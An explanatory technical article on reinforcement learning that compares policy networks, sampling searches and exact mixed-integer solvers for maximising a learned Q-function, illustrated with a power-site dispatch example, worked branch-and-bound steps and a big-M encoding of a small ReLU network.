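# Choosing actions by exact optimisation over a learned Q-function

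## Action values, policies and integer programs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its decisions by trial and error, using only a numerical reward as feedback. Many of its methods use a Q-function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking a particular action in a particular situation. The system still needs a way to choose an action using these estimates. When actions are continuous quantities, such as a motor torque or a power level, a second trained network usually chooses the action. This network is called the policy network, or actor, and the Q-function is then called the critic.

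A less common design gives the Q-function to an optimisation solver instead. The solver searches for the action with the highest estimated value among those that satisfy the stated constraints, and it can prove that no allowed action has a higher one. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) applies this design to simulated control tasks, and *Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions for Coupled Restless Bandits* (Xu, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to problems such as assigning health workers to patients.

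### An hourly decision

A good running example is the small simulated power site in *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Shengren, Vergara and colleagues, 2023), which has solar panels, three generators and a battery. Every hour the operator must set the output of each generator and the rate at which the battery charges or discharges. Running a generator at 100 kW for an hour costs 364 dollars on the cheapest and 1,580 dollars on the most expensive. A link to the public grid can supply or absorb only 30 kW, so the site must come close to meeting its own demand.

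The problem is hard because the hours depend on one another. Two of the generators can change their output by at most 100 kW from one hour to the next, and the largest by at most 200 kW. The battery holds 500 kWh, and an hour of charging at its 100 kW limit adds only 90 kWh because a tenth of the energy is lost in charging. If an operator drains the battery at noon, that energy is not available in the evening.

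The state is the information available when the decision is made, which in this case is the current solar output, the current demand, last hour's generator outputs and the battery's charge. The action is four numbers, one for each of the three generators and one for the battery. The feasible set contains the actions that satisfy every constraint in the current state, so it changes from hour to hour with demand and the previous generator outputs. The reward is a single number received after each action. Shengren and colleagues use the negative of the operating cost, minus a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand.

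The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The dispatch study uses γ = 0.995, so a dollar saved in the last hour of a day is worth about 89 cents in the first hour. With γ = 0, only the current hour would count, and there would be no reason to save charge for the evening. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor is a design choice, like the reward.

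A policy, written π, is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. It can be a neural network or a table of instructions on a control-room wall.

### Two kinds of action value

The Q-function of a policy π is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π from the next step on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ G | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

The expectation E averages over whatever the operator cannot control, such as clouds and demand. The first action a need not be the one π would choose, so Q^π can show when departing from the policy would be better.

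The optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value, and a policy that always takes the greedy action under Q* is optimal.

The two functions are easy to confuse, and a two-hour example shows why that matters. Suppose the site is short of 100 kWh this hour and again next hour. The battery can cover one gap, and a generator can cover the other for 1,000 dollars if it runs now or 1,500 dollars if it runs next hour. If we ignore the discount and act optimally afterwards, holding the battery back now costs 1,000 dollars in total and discharging it now costs 1,500. So Q* is −1,000 for holding and −1,500 for discharging, and the greedy action is to hold.

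Now let π be a policy that never uses the battery. Under Q^π, holding is worth −2,500, since the generator must run in both hours, while discharging now is still worth −1,500, so discharging becomes the greedy action. Both Q-functions are exact, but their greedy actions are opposite, and a solver that maximised Q^π perfectly would waste 500 dollars.

Acting greedily on Q^π still beats following π, by 1,000 dollars in the example. Murphy gives the general result, known as the policy improvement theorem, that a policy which is greedy with respect to the values of π in every state is never worse than π. The next round computes the Q-function of the improved policy and acts greedily on that. In the example, this second round reaches the optimal choice, because the improved policy would use a full battery in the second hour, which makes holding now worth −1,000. When there are finitely many states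 and actions, repeating these steps always ends at an optimal policy. A system that stops partway has a Q-function for some intermediate policy, and exact maximisation over it gives one round of improvement.

### The Bellman equation and bootstrapping

Computing Q* from its definition would mean comparing every possible plan for the future. The Bellman optimality equation avoids this by relating the value of one step to the value of the next:

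Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all actions a′ allowed in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Q* is the only function that satisfies this equation in every state. The equation for Q^π replaces the maximum with an average over the actions that π would take.

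Q-learning turns the equation into a training procedure. The data are recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′): the state, the action, the reward and the state that came next. For each one, the algorithm forms a target

y = r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

from the current estimates and moves Q(s, a) towards it. This is bootstrapping, since the target for one estimate contains another estimate. Murphy illustrates it with a corridor of three cells, a reward of 1 for leaving by the far end, and γ = 0.9. The first episode to reach the end gives the last step a value of 1. The next episode gives the step before it 0.9, and the one after that gives the first step 0.81. The information travels backwards one step at a time.

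Bootstrapping helps a plant operator in two ways. The algorithm can learn from each hour separately, without waiting for the day's total, which is noisy because it sums many random events. It can also use transitions from any source, including the logs of an existing control system that used no learning.

Errors in the value estimates also spread from later states to earlier ones, and taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. When a neural network replaces the table of values and the data come from a policy other than the one being learned, the estimates can grow without limit. A common partial remedy is a target network, a copy of the Q-network that supplies the training targets and is updated slowly or only at intervals.

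### Where the maximum appears

The procedure maximises over actions in two places, which Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*. Computing the training target requires the highest Q-value in the next state, while choosing what to do requires the action with the highest Q-value in the current state.

The two maximisations are the same mathematical problem, but errors in them have different consequences. An inexact maximum at decision time worsens the dispatch in that hour, and perhaps in later hours, whereas an inexact maximum in the training target changes the Q-function itself. The dispatch site makes 24 decisions a day, but a single training step on a batch of 256 transitions, the batch size Shengren and colleagues used, requires 256 maximisations if every target is to contain a true maximum. A designer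 can use different methods for the two, so a claim that a system "uses exact optimisation" is incomplete unless it specifies which maximum is computed exactly.

### When listing the actions stops working

With few actions, both maxima are trivial to compute. The deep Q-network (DQN), known for playing Atari games, had only a few joystick moves to choose between. Its network took in the screen and produced one Q-value for each move, so a program could find the exact maximum by comparing these values.

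The method fails for continuous actions because they cannot be listed. Allowing only certain settings of each quantity makes the list finite, but the number of combinations multiplies with every quantity added. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, give the example of a robot arm with seven joints. Even three settings per joint, about as coarse as control can get, make 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. The dispatch problem has only four quantities, but they need finer steps. There are about 6.4 million combinations in steps of 5 kW and about 3.7 billion in steps of 1 kW. Most of these combinations would miss the demand by more than the grid link can absorb.

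Combinatorial actions are discrete, so one could in principle list them, but there are far too many. Xu and colleagues consider choosing which people in a health programme to reach on a given day. Picking 5 from 20 gives 15,504 possible actions. Picking 20 from 100 gives about 5.4 × 10²⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 17,000 years for one decision. A network with one output per action is infeasible at this size. Xu and colleagues therefore make the action an input alongside the state, so that the network returns a single number for each state-action pair. Evaluating one action then takes little computation, but finding the best one still requires a search over the possible actions.

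Lillicrap and colleagues judged that search "too slow to be practical" if it had to happen at every step with a large network. Their algorithm, DDPG, trains a policy network μ to output an action directly. For each state in a batch, the algorithm computes how the Q-value would change if the action shifted slightly, and adjusts the weights of μ to move its output towards higher value. The policy network replaces both maxima. At decision time the system takes the action μ(s), and the training target uses Q(s′, μ(s′)) instead of the maximum, so Q estimates the value of continuing with μ.

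Policy networks probably became the usual answer because a trained one needs only a single pass to choose an action, however many quantities the action contains. Lillicrap and colleagues also showed that one algorithm with the same settings could solve more than 20 simulated physics tasks. Korkmaz and colleagues note that this approach adds settings to tune, uses more memory, and produces a policy that climbs to a nearby peak of the Q-function, which may not be the highest. An alternative is to restrict the Q-function to a shape whose peak is easy to compute, such as a quadratic in the action, but a quadratic cannot represent a Q-function with several peaks.

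### The tools behind an exact solver

The solver's approach depends on the kind of network that represents the Q-function. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Every unit is therefore either on or off, and as long as none switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The networks in the dispatch study had three layers of 64 units, so 192 units could switch. For a fixed state, the Q-function over actions is a surface made of flat facets joined at creases. Such a surface can have many separate peaks, and Ryu and colleagues note that finding the highest one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance.

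A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function of several variables under linear constraints. The dispatch limits are constraints of this kind. Outputs must add up to demand, each must stay within its range, and none may change too fast. Such constraints define a region with flat sides and no dents. If a best solution exists, it can usually be found at a corner of the region, and any point that no small move within the region can improve is the best overall. Solvers can therefore handle large linear programs efficiently.

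Integer variables can express either-or choices. In the dispatch study, the largest generator always runs, at between 100 and 500 kW. If the operator could also switch it off, its output P would be either 0 or at least 100, and no set of linear constraints on P alone could allow both options while excluding the values in between. Adding a variable z that must be 0 or 1, with the constraint 100z ≤ P ≤ 500z, excludes them. A problem with linear constraints and a linear objective in which some variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer program, or MIP. A 0-1 variable can also represent the on-off switch in each ReLU unit, which allows a Q-network to become part of a MIP. Integer variables make the problem harder because they split the allowed region into separate pieces, and the number of pieces can double with every 0-1 variable.

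Branch and bound is the standard way to search those pieces without visiting all of them. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig devised it at the London School of Economics in 1960. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) describes it as still the backbone of the most competitive solvers. A small problem illustrates the steps: maximise 5x + 4y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, where x and y are non-negative integers.

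1. Drop the whole-number requirement and solve the linear program that remains, known as the relaxation. The answer is x = 3, y = 1.5, with value 21. Since the relaxation allows everything the original problem does and more, no whole-number solution can exceed 21.
2. Because y = 1.5 is not allowed, split the problem in two, one branch with y ≤ 1 and one with y ≥ 2. The relaxations give bounds of 20.67 and 18.
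3. In the branch with y ≤ 1 the relaxation has x = 3.33, so split again. The part with x ≤ 3 gives x = 3, y = 1, a whole-number solution worth 19.
4. The part with x ≥ 4 gives x = 4, y = 0, worth 20. This is the new best solution.
5. The branch with y ≥ 2 cannot contain anything better than 18, so discard it. The search is over, and 20 is optimal.

Rounding the first answer down would have given 19, and rounding it up would have broken a constraint. In the worst case the tree of branches still grows exponentially with the number of integer variables. Modern solvers keep it smaller by simplifying the problem first, adding constraints that tighten the relaxations, and using quick heuristics to find good solutions early.

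The bounds are also useful when time runs out. A solver that stopped after step 3 would have a solution worth 19 and a proof that nothing exceeds 20.67, leaving an optimality gap of 1.67. Even "exact" solvers normally stop at a small positive gap. Hoen and Gleixner report defaults between 0.01% and 0.0001% for commercial products. These solvers also use rounded arithmetic, which can in principle invalidate a proof. When Hoen and Gleixner rechecked the decisions of the open-source solver SCIP in exact arithmetic, the overwhelming majority were correct, and the errors were concentrated in numerically difficult problems. A learned Q-function's estimates may well be off by several per cent, so solver inaccuracies of that size will seldom matter.

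## What a policy network, a search and an exact solver each optimise

A policy network and a solver can use the same Q-function and still choose very different actions because they solve different optimisation problems, both of which differ from the site operator's problem. Solver tolerances rarely explain the difference in actions.

The operator wants the policy with the highest expected return:

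maximise over π: E[ G | follow π ]

Training a policy network μ with weights φ means looking for the weights that solve

maximise over φ: the average of Q(s, μ_φ(s)) over the stored states s

A solver receives one state s, with its feasible set F(s), and solves

maximise over a in F(s): Q(s, a)

Only the operator's problem contains the true return. The other two problems use Q, which is an estimate, so even a perfect solution to either one gives the highest estimate but not necessarily the highest return. Measuring the true return requires running the policy on the site or in a good simulator.

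### An average over states, climbed in small steps

*An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) names averaging as a key difference between training a policy and optimising a single trajectory. As an extreme example, suppose a policy can adjust only the battery's discharge rate, which must be the same in every hour. The best rate is 0 kW in 90% of the stored hours and 100 kW in the other 10%. If the estimated value falls with the square of the distance from the best rate, the average estimated value is highest at 10 kW, which is 10 kW too high in most hours and 90 kW too low in the rest.

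A real policy network has thousands of weights and can distinguish between the hours. But all states share those weights, so an update that improves the network's actions in common states can worsen them in rare ones. An exact solver avoids this trade-off because it optimises the action for each state separately.

The policy network also climbs only locally. The gradient that updates its weights is

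average over s of: ∇_a Q(s, a) at a = μ_φ(s), times ∇_φ μ_φ(s)

The left factor is the slope of the Q-function at the network's current output, and the right factor converts a desired change in the action into changes in the weights. The update doesn't use the Q-function's values at actions further away. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the network as learning to predict the maximising action by following the gradient to a local maximum.

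Suppose that in one state of the power site, the policy network discharges the battery at 20 kW and the generators cover the rest of the demand. The estimated Q-value is −600 dollars at this discharge rate. It rises to −560 at 30 kW, falls to −700 at 60 kW, and rises again to −450 at 90 kW. Training follows the slope from 20 kW to 30 kW and stops there. An exact solver returns 90 kW, where the estimate is highest.

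Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, define the shortfall in a state as

Δ(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ(s))

In the example it is 110 dollars once the network has settled at 30 kW. To study such cases, Jain and colleagues altered simulated robots so that only actions inside certain spheres had any effect, which gave the Q-function several separate peaks. They trained an agent with three policy networks to optimal performance, then removed two of them and left the Q-function unchanged. Performance dropped considerably, so the remaining network could not find the good actions even with a good Q-function. On the unaltered robots, a single network did as well as the alternatives.

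Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, call this kind of shortfall an amortisation gap, because a policy network optimises once, during training, and spreads that computation over all later decisions. They found gaps too small to matter when they evaluated finished policies on standard simulated robots. However, they measured each gap by running further gradient ascent. In the battery example, this would also stop at 30 kW and give a gap of zero, while an exact solver would find the full gap of 110 dollars. Their result is therefore weak evidence about problems with several peaks.

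A policy network μ also depends on its earlier versions. Many of its stored states come from them, with some random exploration added, and each update starts from the network's previous output. The policy also affects what the critic learns, since the critic estimates the value of continuing with μ, whereas a true maximum in the training target would push it towards Q*. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) compares the two targets on a tiny tabular problem. Learning reached the optimal values sooner with the maximum, because with the policy-based target it depended on the policy improving first. With random noise added to the estimates, the target with the maximum led to values that were too high, while the policy-based target was much less sensitive to the noise.

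After training, a system with a policy network normally discards the Q-function, whereas a solver needs it for every decision. But the solver can apply a changed constraint immediately. If the limit on the site's grid link drops from 30 kW to 20 kW, an engineer changes one number in the solver's constraints. A policy network would need retraining or some correction to its output.

### Searching harder without a proof

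Several methods search for actions with higher Q-values than the policy network's action, but cannot prove that they have found the highest. In rough order of how widely they usually search, they are best-of-N sampling, gradient ascent on the action, and the cross-entropy method, though any of them can happen to do best in a particular state.

Best-of-N sampling draws N actions from a policy that includes some randomness, evaluates Q for each, and takes the highest. If a fraction p of the policy's draws falls in a good region, the chance that at least one of N draws lands there is

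1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01, a hundred draws succeed 63% of the time. But p can be much smaller. If the policy in the battery example adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 kW to its 20 kW output, it proposes 75 kW or more about twice in 100 million draws, so the search will not find the higher peak with any practical N. Sampling from the policy limits both how much the search can gain and how far it can stray from what the policy already does.

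Jain and colleagues found that random variation around one policy network is not enough when actions have many dimensions. Their alternative trains additional networks on altered copies of the Q-function. Given an action a₀ from the original network, the altered function is

Ψ(s, a) = max{ Q(s, a), Q(s, a₀) }

Ψ raises every Q-value below the best one found so far to that level, which removes the lower peaks. In the battery example, only the peak around 90 kW remains. Ψ has no slope to follow where it is flat, so the method trains a smooth approximation of it for the next network to climb. The system then picks the proposal with the highest Q-value. In one of the paper's tests on MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, adding networks raised the return from 1,108 to 3,517 and the time per decision from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds.

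Gradient ascent can also work on the action directly:

a ← a + η ∇_a Q(s, a)

Gradient ascent starts from a seed action and repeatedly moves it uphill by a step of size η until the Q-value changes by less than a set tolerance or the steps run out. If a step leaves the allowed range, the program can move the action back to the nearest allowed point. Training a policy network uses the same slope but averages over states, whereas here the slope changes one action in one state. The search is still local, so a start at 20 kW ends at 30 kW and misses the higher peak that a second start at 70 kW would find.

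In a ReLU network, the slope is constant on each flat facet and jumps at the creases. Because it does not shrink to zero near a peak, a fixed step can keep overshooting. Marino and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a trained network that takes the current proposal and its gradient and outputs a better proposal. Five repetitions per decision were normally enough. The method needed roughly a tenth of the computation of a standard gradient optimiser or the cross-entropy method, though the computation still grows with every repetition.

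The cross-entropy method (CEM) needs no gradients. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a starting distribution over actions, usually a Gaussian wide enough to cover the plausible range.
2. Draw N actions from it and evaluate Q for each.
3. Keep the M actions with the highest values.
4. Fit a new Gaussian to those M actions, using their mean and spread.
5. Return to step 2 with the new Gaussian, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the distribution settles.

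In the battery example, a first batch spread over the whole range would probably contain several actions near 90 kW, and the next batch would concentrate there. CEM can fail when the highest peak is so narrow that the first batch misses it. Two peaks of equal height can also cause trouble, because a single Gaussian fitted to both has its mean in the valley between them.

The best-known use of CEM on a learned Q-function is *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), a robot-grasping system. Its Q-network had 1.2 million parameters and learned from more than 580,000 grasp attempts by seven robots. Each action consisted of eight numbers for moving and turning the gripper, opening or closing it, and ending the attempt. CEM ran for two rounds with N = 64 and M = 6, so each choice took 128 evaluations of the Q-function. The same search computed the training targets, using 1,000 parallel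 jobs. After further training on new attempts, the robots succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects they had not seen before.

Kalashnikov and colleagues avoided a policy network because training one alongside a critic is often unstable, and repeated retuning was impractical at that scale. Their result shows that a rough search can be good enough when the action has few dimensions. Nobody computed the exact maxima, so we don't know how much value the search missed.

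CEM scales poorly with the number of dimensions, and hard constraints make the scaling worse. At the power site, a sampler would have to discard or repair most of its candidates because they miss the demand by too much. A mixed-integer program (MIP) can include the balance constraint directly. Ryu and colleagues compared gradient ascent, CEM and a MIP inside training, and point out that only the MIP guarantees a global maximum.

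### Q-functions built to be easy to maximise

Another approach restricts the form of the Q-function, rather than changing the search, so that finding its maximum takes little or no computation. This can remove all search error, but it may also introduce a new error, since a function that is easy to maximise may not fit the true values.

The simplest version is a single quadratic hill. Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, call it the normalised advantage function (NAF):

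Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ (a − μ(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − μ(s))

A neural network outputs V, μ and P for each state, and Q(s, a) is V(s) minus a quadratic term in a − μ(s), weighted by P. Because P is a positive-definite matrix, this term is zero at a = μ(s) and positive everywhere else, so Q reaches its maximum, V(s), at a = μ(s). Like a policy network, μ maps each state to an action, but it is part of the Q-function and learns from the same loss.

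If μ(s) violates a constraint, the solver has to find the feasible action with the highest Q-value instead. This is still easy with linear constraints, because a concave quadratic has no misleading local maxima and the problem needs no integer variables. A more serious limitation is that a quadratic can have only one peak. If it is fitted to the two battery peaks at 30 kW and 90 kW, its maximum could easily fall near 60 kW, which is the worst choice between them.

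Input-convex networks allow a much wider range of shapes. In *Input Convex Neural Networks*, Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016) build a network for −Q that is convex in the action, so Q is a single hill, though not necessarily a symmetrical or smooth one. Each layer must put non-negative weights on the previous layer's outputs and use an activation function that is convex and never decreases, such as ReLU. The action also feeds directly into every layer, with weights of either sign. These rules are enough because adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. They apply only to the part of the network that handles the action, so Q can depend on the state as freely as in an ordinary network.

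For such a network, solving a linear program gives the exact maximum. Minimising −Q pushes every ReLU output down to its lowest permitted value, which is the correct one, so the program needs no 0-1 variables to record which units are on. Amos and colleagues nevertheless considered the linear program impractical and used an approximate method, typically with five iterations. Their method maintains a bound on the optimum, which gives an optimality gap.

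*Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) proves that input-convex networks can approximate any convex function to any desired accuracy, provided the function does not change arbitrarily fast and its inputs stay in a bounded region. The only real restriction, then, is that the learned value can have only one peak as the action varies. Kalashnikov and colleagues rejected input-convex networks for this reason. In grasping, the value is high for reaching towards either of two objects and low for reaching into the gap between them.

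Control points remove the single-hill restriction. Korkmaz and colleagues revived this idea from the 1990s in October 2025, in an algorithm called Q3C. For each state, a network proposes N actions â₁, …, â_N, the control points, and a second network estimates their values Q̂₁, …, Q̂_N. The value of any other action is a weighted average of these:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Q̂ᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / ( |a − âᵢ|² + cᵢ (Q̂_max − Q̂ᵢ) )

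Here Q̂_max is the largest of the N values, and cᵢ ≥ 0 controls the smoothing. The maximum must lie at a control point. Because all the weights are positive, the weighted average cannot exceed Q̂_max for any action. As a approaches the control point that has this value, both terms in the denominator of its weight go to zero, so its weight grows without limit and the average tends to Q̂_max. A program therefore only has to compare N numbers to find the greedy action.

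With enough control points, the formula can approximate any continuous Q-function. Korkmaz and colleagues usually needed about 20, but used 70 for a simulated hand with 26 action dimensions. Earlier attempts to combine control points with deep networks worked badly, partly because the points clustered at the edges of the action range. Q3C adds a penalty for points that lie close together. Without the penalty, the return on the HalfCheetah running task fell from 9,469 to 5,283.

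The main comparison is with TD3, a successor of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in its targets. The tasks marked "restricted" use the same kind of altered robots that Jain and colleagues used. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation of the final return over ten training runs.

| Task | TD3 | NAF | Q3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,113 ± 888 | 501 ± 241 | 3,206 ± 407 |
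| HalfCheetah | 9,985 ± 1,077 | 3,532 ± 803 | 9,469 ± 949 |
| Walker2d | 4,771 ± 560 | 2,180 ± 1,035 | 3,977 ± 880 |
| Ant | 5,168 ± 673 | −18 ± 0.3 | 3,698 ± 1,315 |
| Inverted pendulum, restricted | 783 ± 349 | 910 ± 120 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Hopper, restricted | 1,407 ± 1,163 | 462 ± 389 | 1,974 ± 1,170 |
| HalfCheetah, restricted | 2,277 ± 2,037 | 4,867 ± 1,488 | 4,358 ± 1,503 |

An exact maximum brought little or no benefit on the standard tasks, and the policy network was clearly better on Ant. Q3C beat TD3 on every restricted task, although the Hopper runs varied so much that the difference there is uncertain. The quadratic did best on the restricted HalfCheetah, so a task with awkward constraints does not always need a Q-function with many peaks. Not all policy networks fail on that task either, since PPO, which trains a policy on freshly collected data, reached the target return in one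 hour, compared with four for Q3C.

These restrictions also differ from the constraints at the power site. A forbidden action simply had no effect on the robot. The maximiser did not receive the constraints, so the Q-function had to learn from experience that such actions were worth little. If a stated constraint excludes the best control point, the best remaining action may lie between control points, and comparing the values at the N control points no longer finds it. Control points therefore work well for finding an exact maximum over a simple box of actions, but they cannot replace a solver when the feasible set changes from hour to hour.

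### When a higher value means a better policy

All these methods raise the estimated value of the chosen action. The policy improvement theorem gives the conditions under which this also raises the true return. Let π be the current policy and π′ a new one. If

Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, π(s)) in every state s,

then the expected return of π′ is at least as high as that of π from every starting state.

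The proof switches the operator from π to π′ one hour at a time. By assumption, following π′ for the first hour and π from then on is no worse than following π throughout. The assumption also applies in whatever state the first hour leads to, so following π′ for the second hour as well is again no worse. Repeating this step extends π′ to as many hours as needed for discounting to make the rest negligible.

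The policy improvement theorem requires the exact Q^π and applies to any action with a higher Q^π than the current one. Jain and colleagues use this to show that picking the best of several proposals is already an improvement. An exact maximiser also satisfies the condition and gives the largest possible one-step gain in every state.

A learned estimate has a value error e(s, a), the estimate minus the true value. The real gain from switching actions for one step is then

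real gain = estimated gain − ( e(s, π′(s)) − e(s, π(s)) )

An error that is the same for both actions cancels out, so a critic that overvalues every action by 1,000 dollars still ranks them correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the error is larger for the new action than for the old one. A larger error is likely when the critic has seen many actions like the old one and none like the new one.

Suppose the site's records contain discharge rates between 10 and 40 kW, and the Q-function is accurate in that range. Moving from 20 to 30 kW has an estimated gain of 40 dollars, and the real gain will be close to that. Moving from 20 to 90 kW has an estimated gain of 150 dollars, but the Q-function can't show whether that estimate is right. If it is, the solver gains 150 dollars, while a policy network that stops at 30 kW gains only about 40. If the true value at 90 kW is −900 dollars instead of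 the estimated −450, the move loses 300 dollars, even though the solver's proof that 90 kW has the highest estimate is correct.

More data of the same kind would not help. Gu and colleagues added good trajectories from a planner to their training data and often saw little improvement. Their explanation is that the learner must also experience bad actions to tell which actions are better. Logs from a well-run plant have the same weakness, because careful operators rarely try bad settings.

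Small losses at each step also add up. If the new policy is worse than the old one by at most δ dollars per step, as measured by the true Q^π, the total loss is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …). With γ = 0.995, that is about 23δ over a day of 24 hourly steps, so losing 10 dollars an hour could cost roughly 227 dollars. Over an infinite horizon, the loss could reach 200δ.

### Is a weak optimiser safer?

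The battery example suggests a reason to keep the policy network. The network moves in small steps from actions it has already tried, so it is less likely to reach a distant action whose learned Q-value is misleadingly high. A solver searches the whole feasible set and will find such an action if there is one.

With the usual two-critic target, Marino and colleagues' stronger optimiser produced more overestimation than an ordinary policy network, and its policy changed faster during training. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) also warns that a better optimiser of an inaccurate value estimate may produce a worse policy on the real system.

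But policy networks exploit critic errors too. According to the tutorial, ordinary ones can over-optimise the value estimate early in training. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025), which uses historical records to start up chemical plants, describes policy networks that learn to seek out regions where the critic wrongly predicts high values. Each update is small, but training in Ryu and colleagues' experiments ran for 200,000 to 500,000 steps, long enough for a network's output to drift towards actions that the critic overvalues. TD3's designers evidently expected this problem, because besides using two critics, the algorithm adds noise to the actions in its training targets specifically to make errors in the Q-function harder to exploit.

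A system that keeps collecting data will eventually try its overvalued actions, get poor results and correct its estimates. Omura and colleagues consider some early overestimation useful because it makes the learner try more actions. A system trained only on fixed historical records can't correct its estimates this way, and its policy network can keep drifting toward overvalued actions for as long as training lasts.

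Stronger optimisation does not always hurt performance. When Marino and colleagues increased the penalty for disagreement between the two critics from 1 to 2.5 times the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, overestimation fell, and their stronger optimiser matched or beat the ordinary policy network on every task they tested. They also found that more optimisation steps during training generally improved performance, though they caution that this depends on the value estimator.

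A policy network probably encounters fewer of the critic's errors far from the data than a solver using the same critic, particularly if training is short and starts from sensible behaviour. But this is a poor safety measure, because it is a side effect of the starting point, the step size and the length of training, and no setting directly limits how far the policy may move from the data. Durkin and colleagues point out that an engineer can write such a limit into a solver's optimisation problem. A solver without one has no comparable protection, so replacing a policy network with a solver and changing nothing else removes a safeguard that the designer may not have known was there.

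## Writing a learned Q-function as an integer program

Linear constraints can reproduce a Q-network's output exactly if each ReLU unit has a 0-1 variable indicating whether it is on or off. Researchers used this encoding to verify trained networks before Ryu and colleagues applied it to Q-functions.

### From the network to the constraints

The trained weights stay fixed. The variables are the action and the numbers it produces inside the network. The translation has seven steps:

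1. Fix the state. Each unit in the first layer adds up a state part, an action part and a constant. With the state known, the state part is just another constant.
2. Bound the action by giving each of its quantities a lower and an upper limit.
3. Propagate these limits through the layers to find the range of every unit's weighted sum.
4. Replace each ReLU by four inequalities and one 0-1 variable.
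5. Chain the layers, so that the outputs of one are the inputs of the next.
6. Add the constraints on the action.
7. Maximise the output of the last layer, which is linear.

In step 2, it helps to use everything known about the current hour. The middle generator at the power site can run at between 50 and 375 kW. If it ran at 200 kW last hour and can change by at most 100 kW, its limits for this hour are 100 and 300 kW. Every range computed in step 3 then becomes narrower or stays the same.

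Step 3 is simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes v = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, and each input xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The sum is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and inputs with negative weights are at their upper limits. The highest sum reverses this:

L = b + Σ (wⱼ > 0) wⱼlⱼ + Σ (wⱼ < 0) wⱼuⱼ

U = b + Σ (wⱼ > 0) wⱼuⱼ + Σ (wⱼ < 0) wⱼlⱼ

After the ReLU, the output lies between max(L, 0) and max(U, 0), and these become the input limits for the next layer.

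Step 4 uses L and U. Let h be the unit's output and δ a variable that must be 0 or 1. The four inequalities are

- h ≥ v
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ v − L(1 − δ)
- h ≤ Uδ

If δ = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ v, which together with the first gives h = v. The second then requires v to be at least zero, and the fourth has no effect because v never exceeds U. If δ = 0, the fourth inequality forces h to zero, the first requires v to be at most zero, and the third has no effect because v is never below L. Either way, h = max(0, v).

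L and U are called big-M constants because each must be large enough in magnitude to switch off an inequality that should not apply. A unit needs no 0-1 variable if L ≥ 0, since it is then always on and h = v, or if U ≤ 0, since it is then always off and h = 0. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, calls such units stable. Only unstable units need 0-1 variables.

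For step 6, Shengren and colleagues add the power balance and the limits on how fast the generators can change their output. The solver handles these together with the constraints that describe the neural network.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a Q-function of a single action quantity a between 0 and 10:

Q(a) = ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 3) + 2 ReLU(a − 5)

It rises to 3 at a = 3, falls to 1 at a = 5 and rises again to 6 at a = 10. Gradient ascent from a = 2 would stop at the lower peak.

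The weighted sums of the three units range from 0 to 10, from −3 to 7 and from −5 to 5. The first unit is always active, so its output is simply a. The other two need a 0-1 variable each, and the program is

maximise a − 2h₂ + 2h₃

subject to

- 0 ≤ a ≤ 10
- h₂ ≥ a − 3, h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ a − 3δ₂, h₂ ≤ 7δ₂
- h₃ ≥ a − 5, h₃ ≥ 0, h₃ ≤ a − 5δ₃, h₃ ≤ 5δ₃
- δ₂ and δ₃ are 0 or 1

Two such variables have four combinations, but one is impossible because the third unit cannot be on (a ≥ 5) while the second is off (a ≤ 3).

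| δ₂ | δ₃ | Range of a | Q(a) | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3 | a | 3, at a = 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 to 5 | 6 − a | 3, at a = 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 to 10 | a − 4 | 6, at a = 10 |

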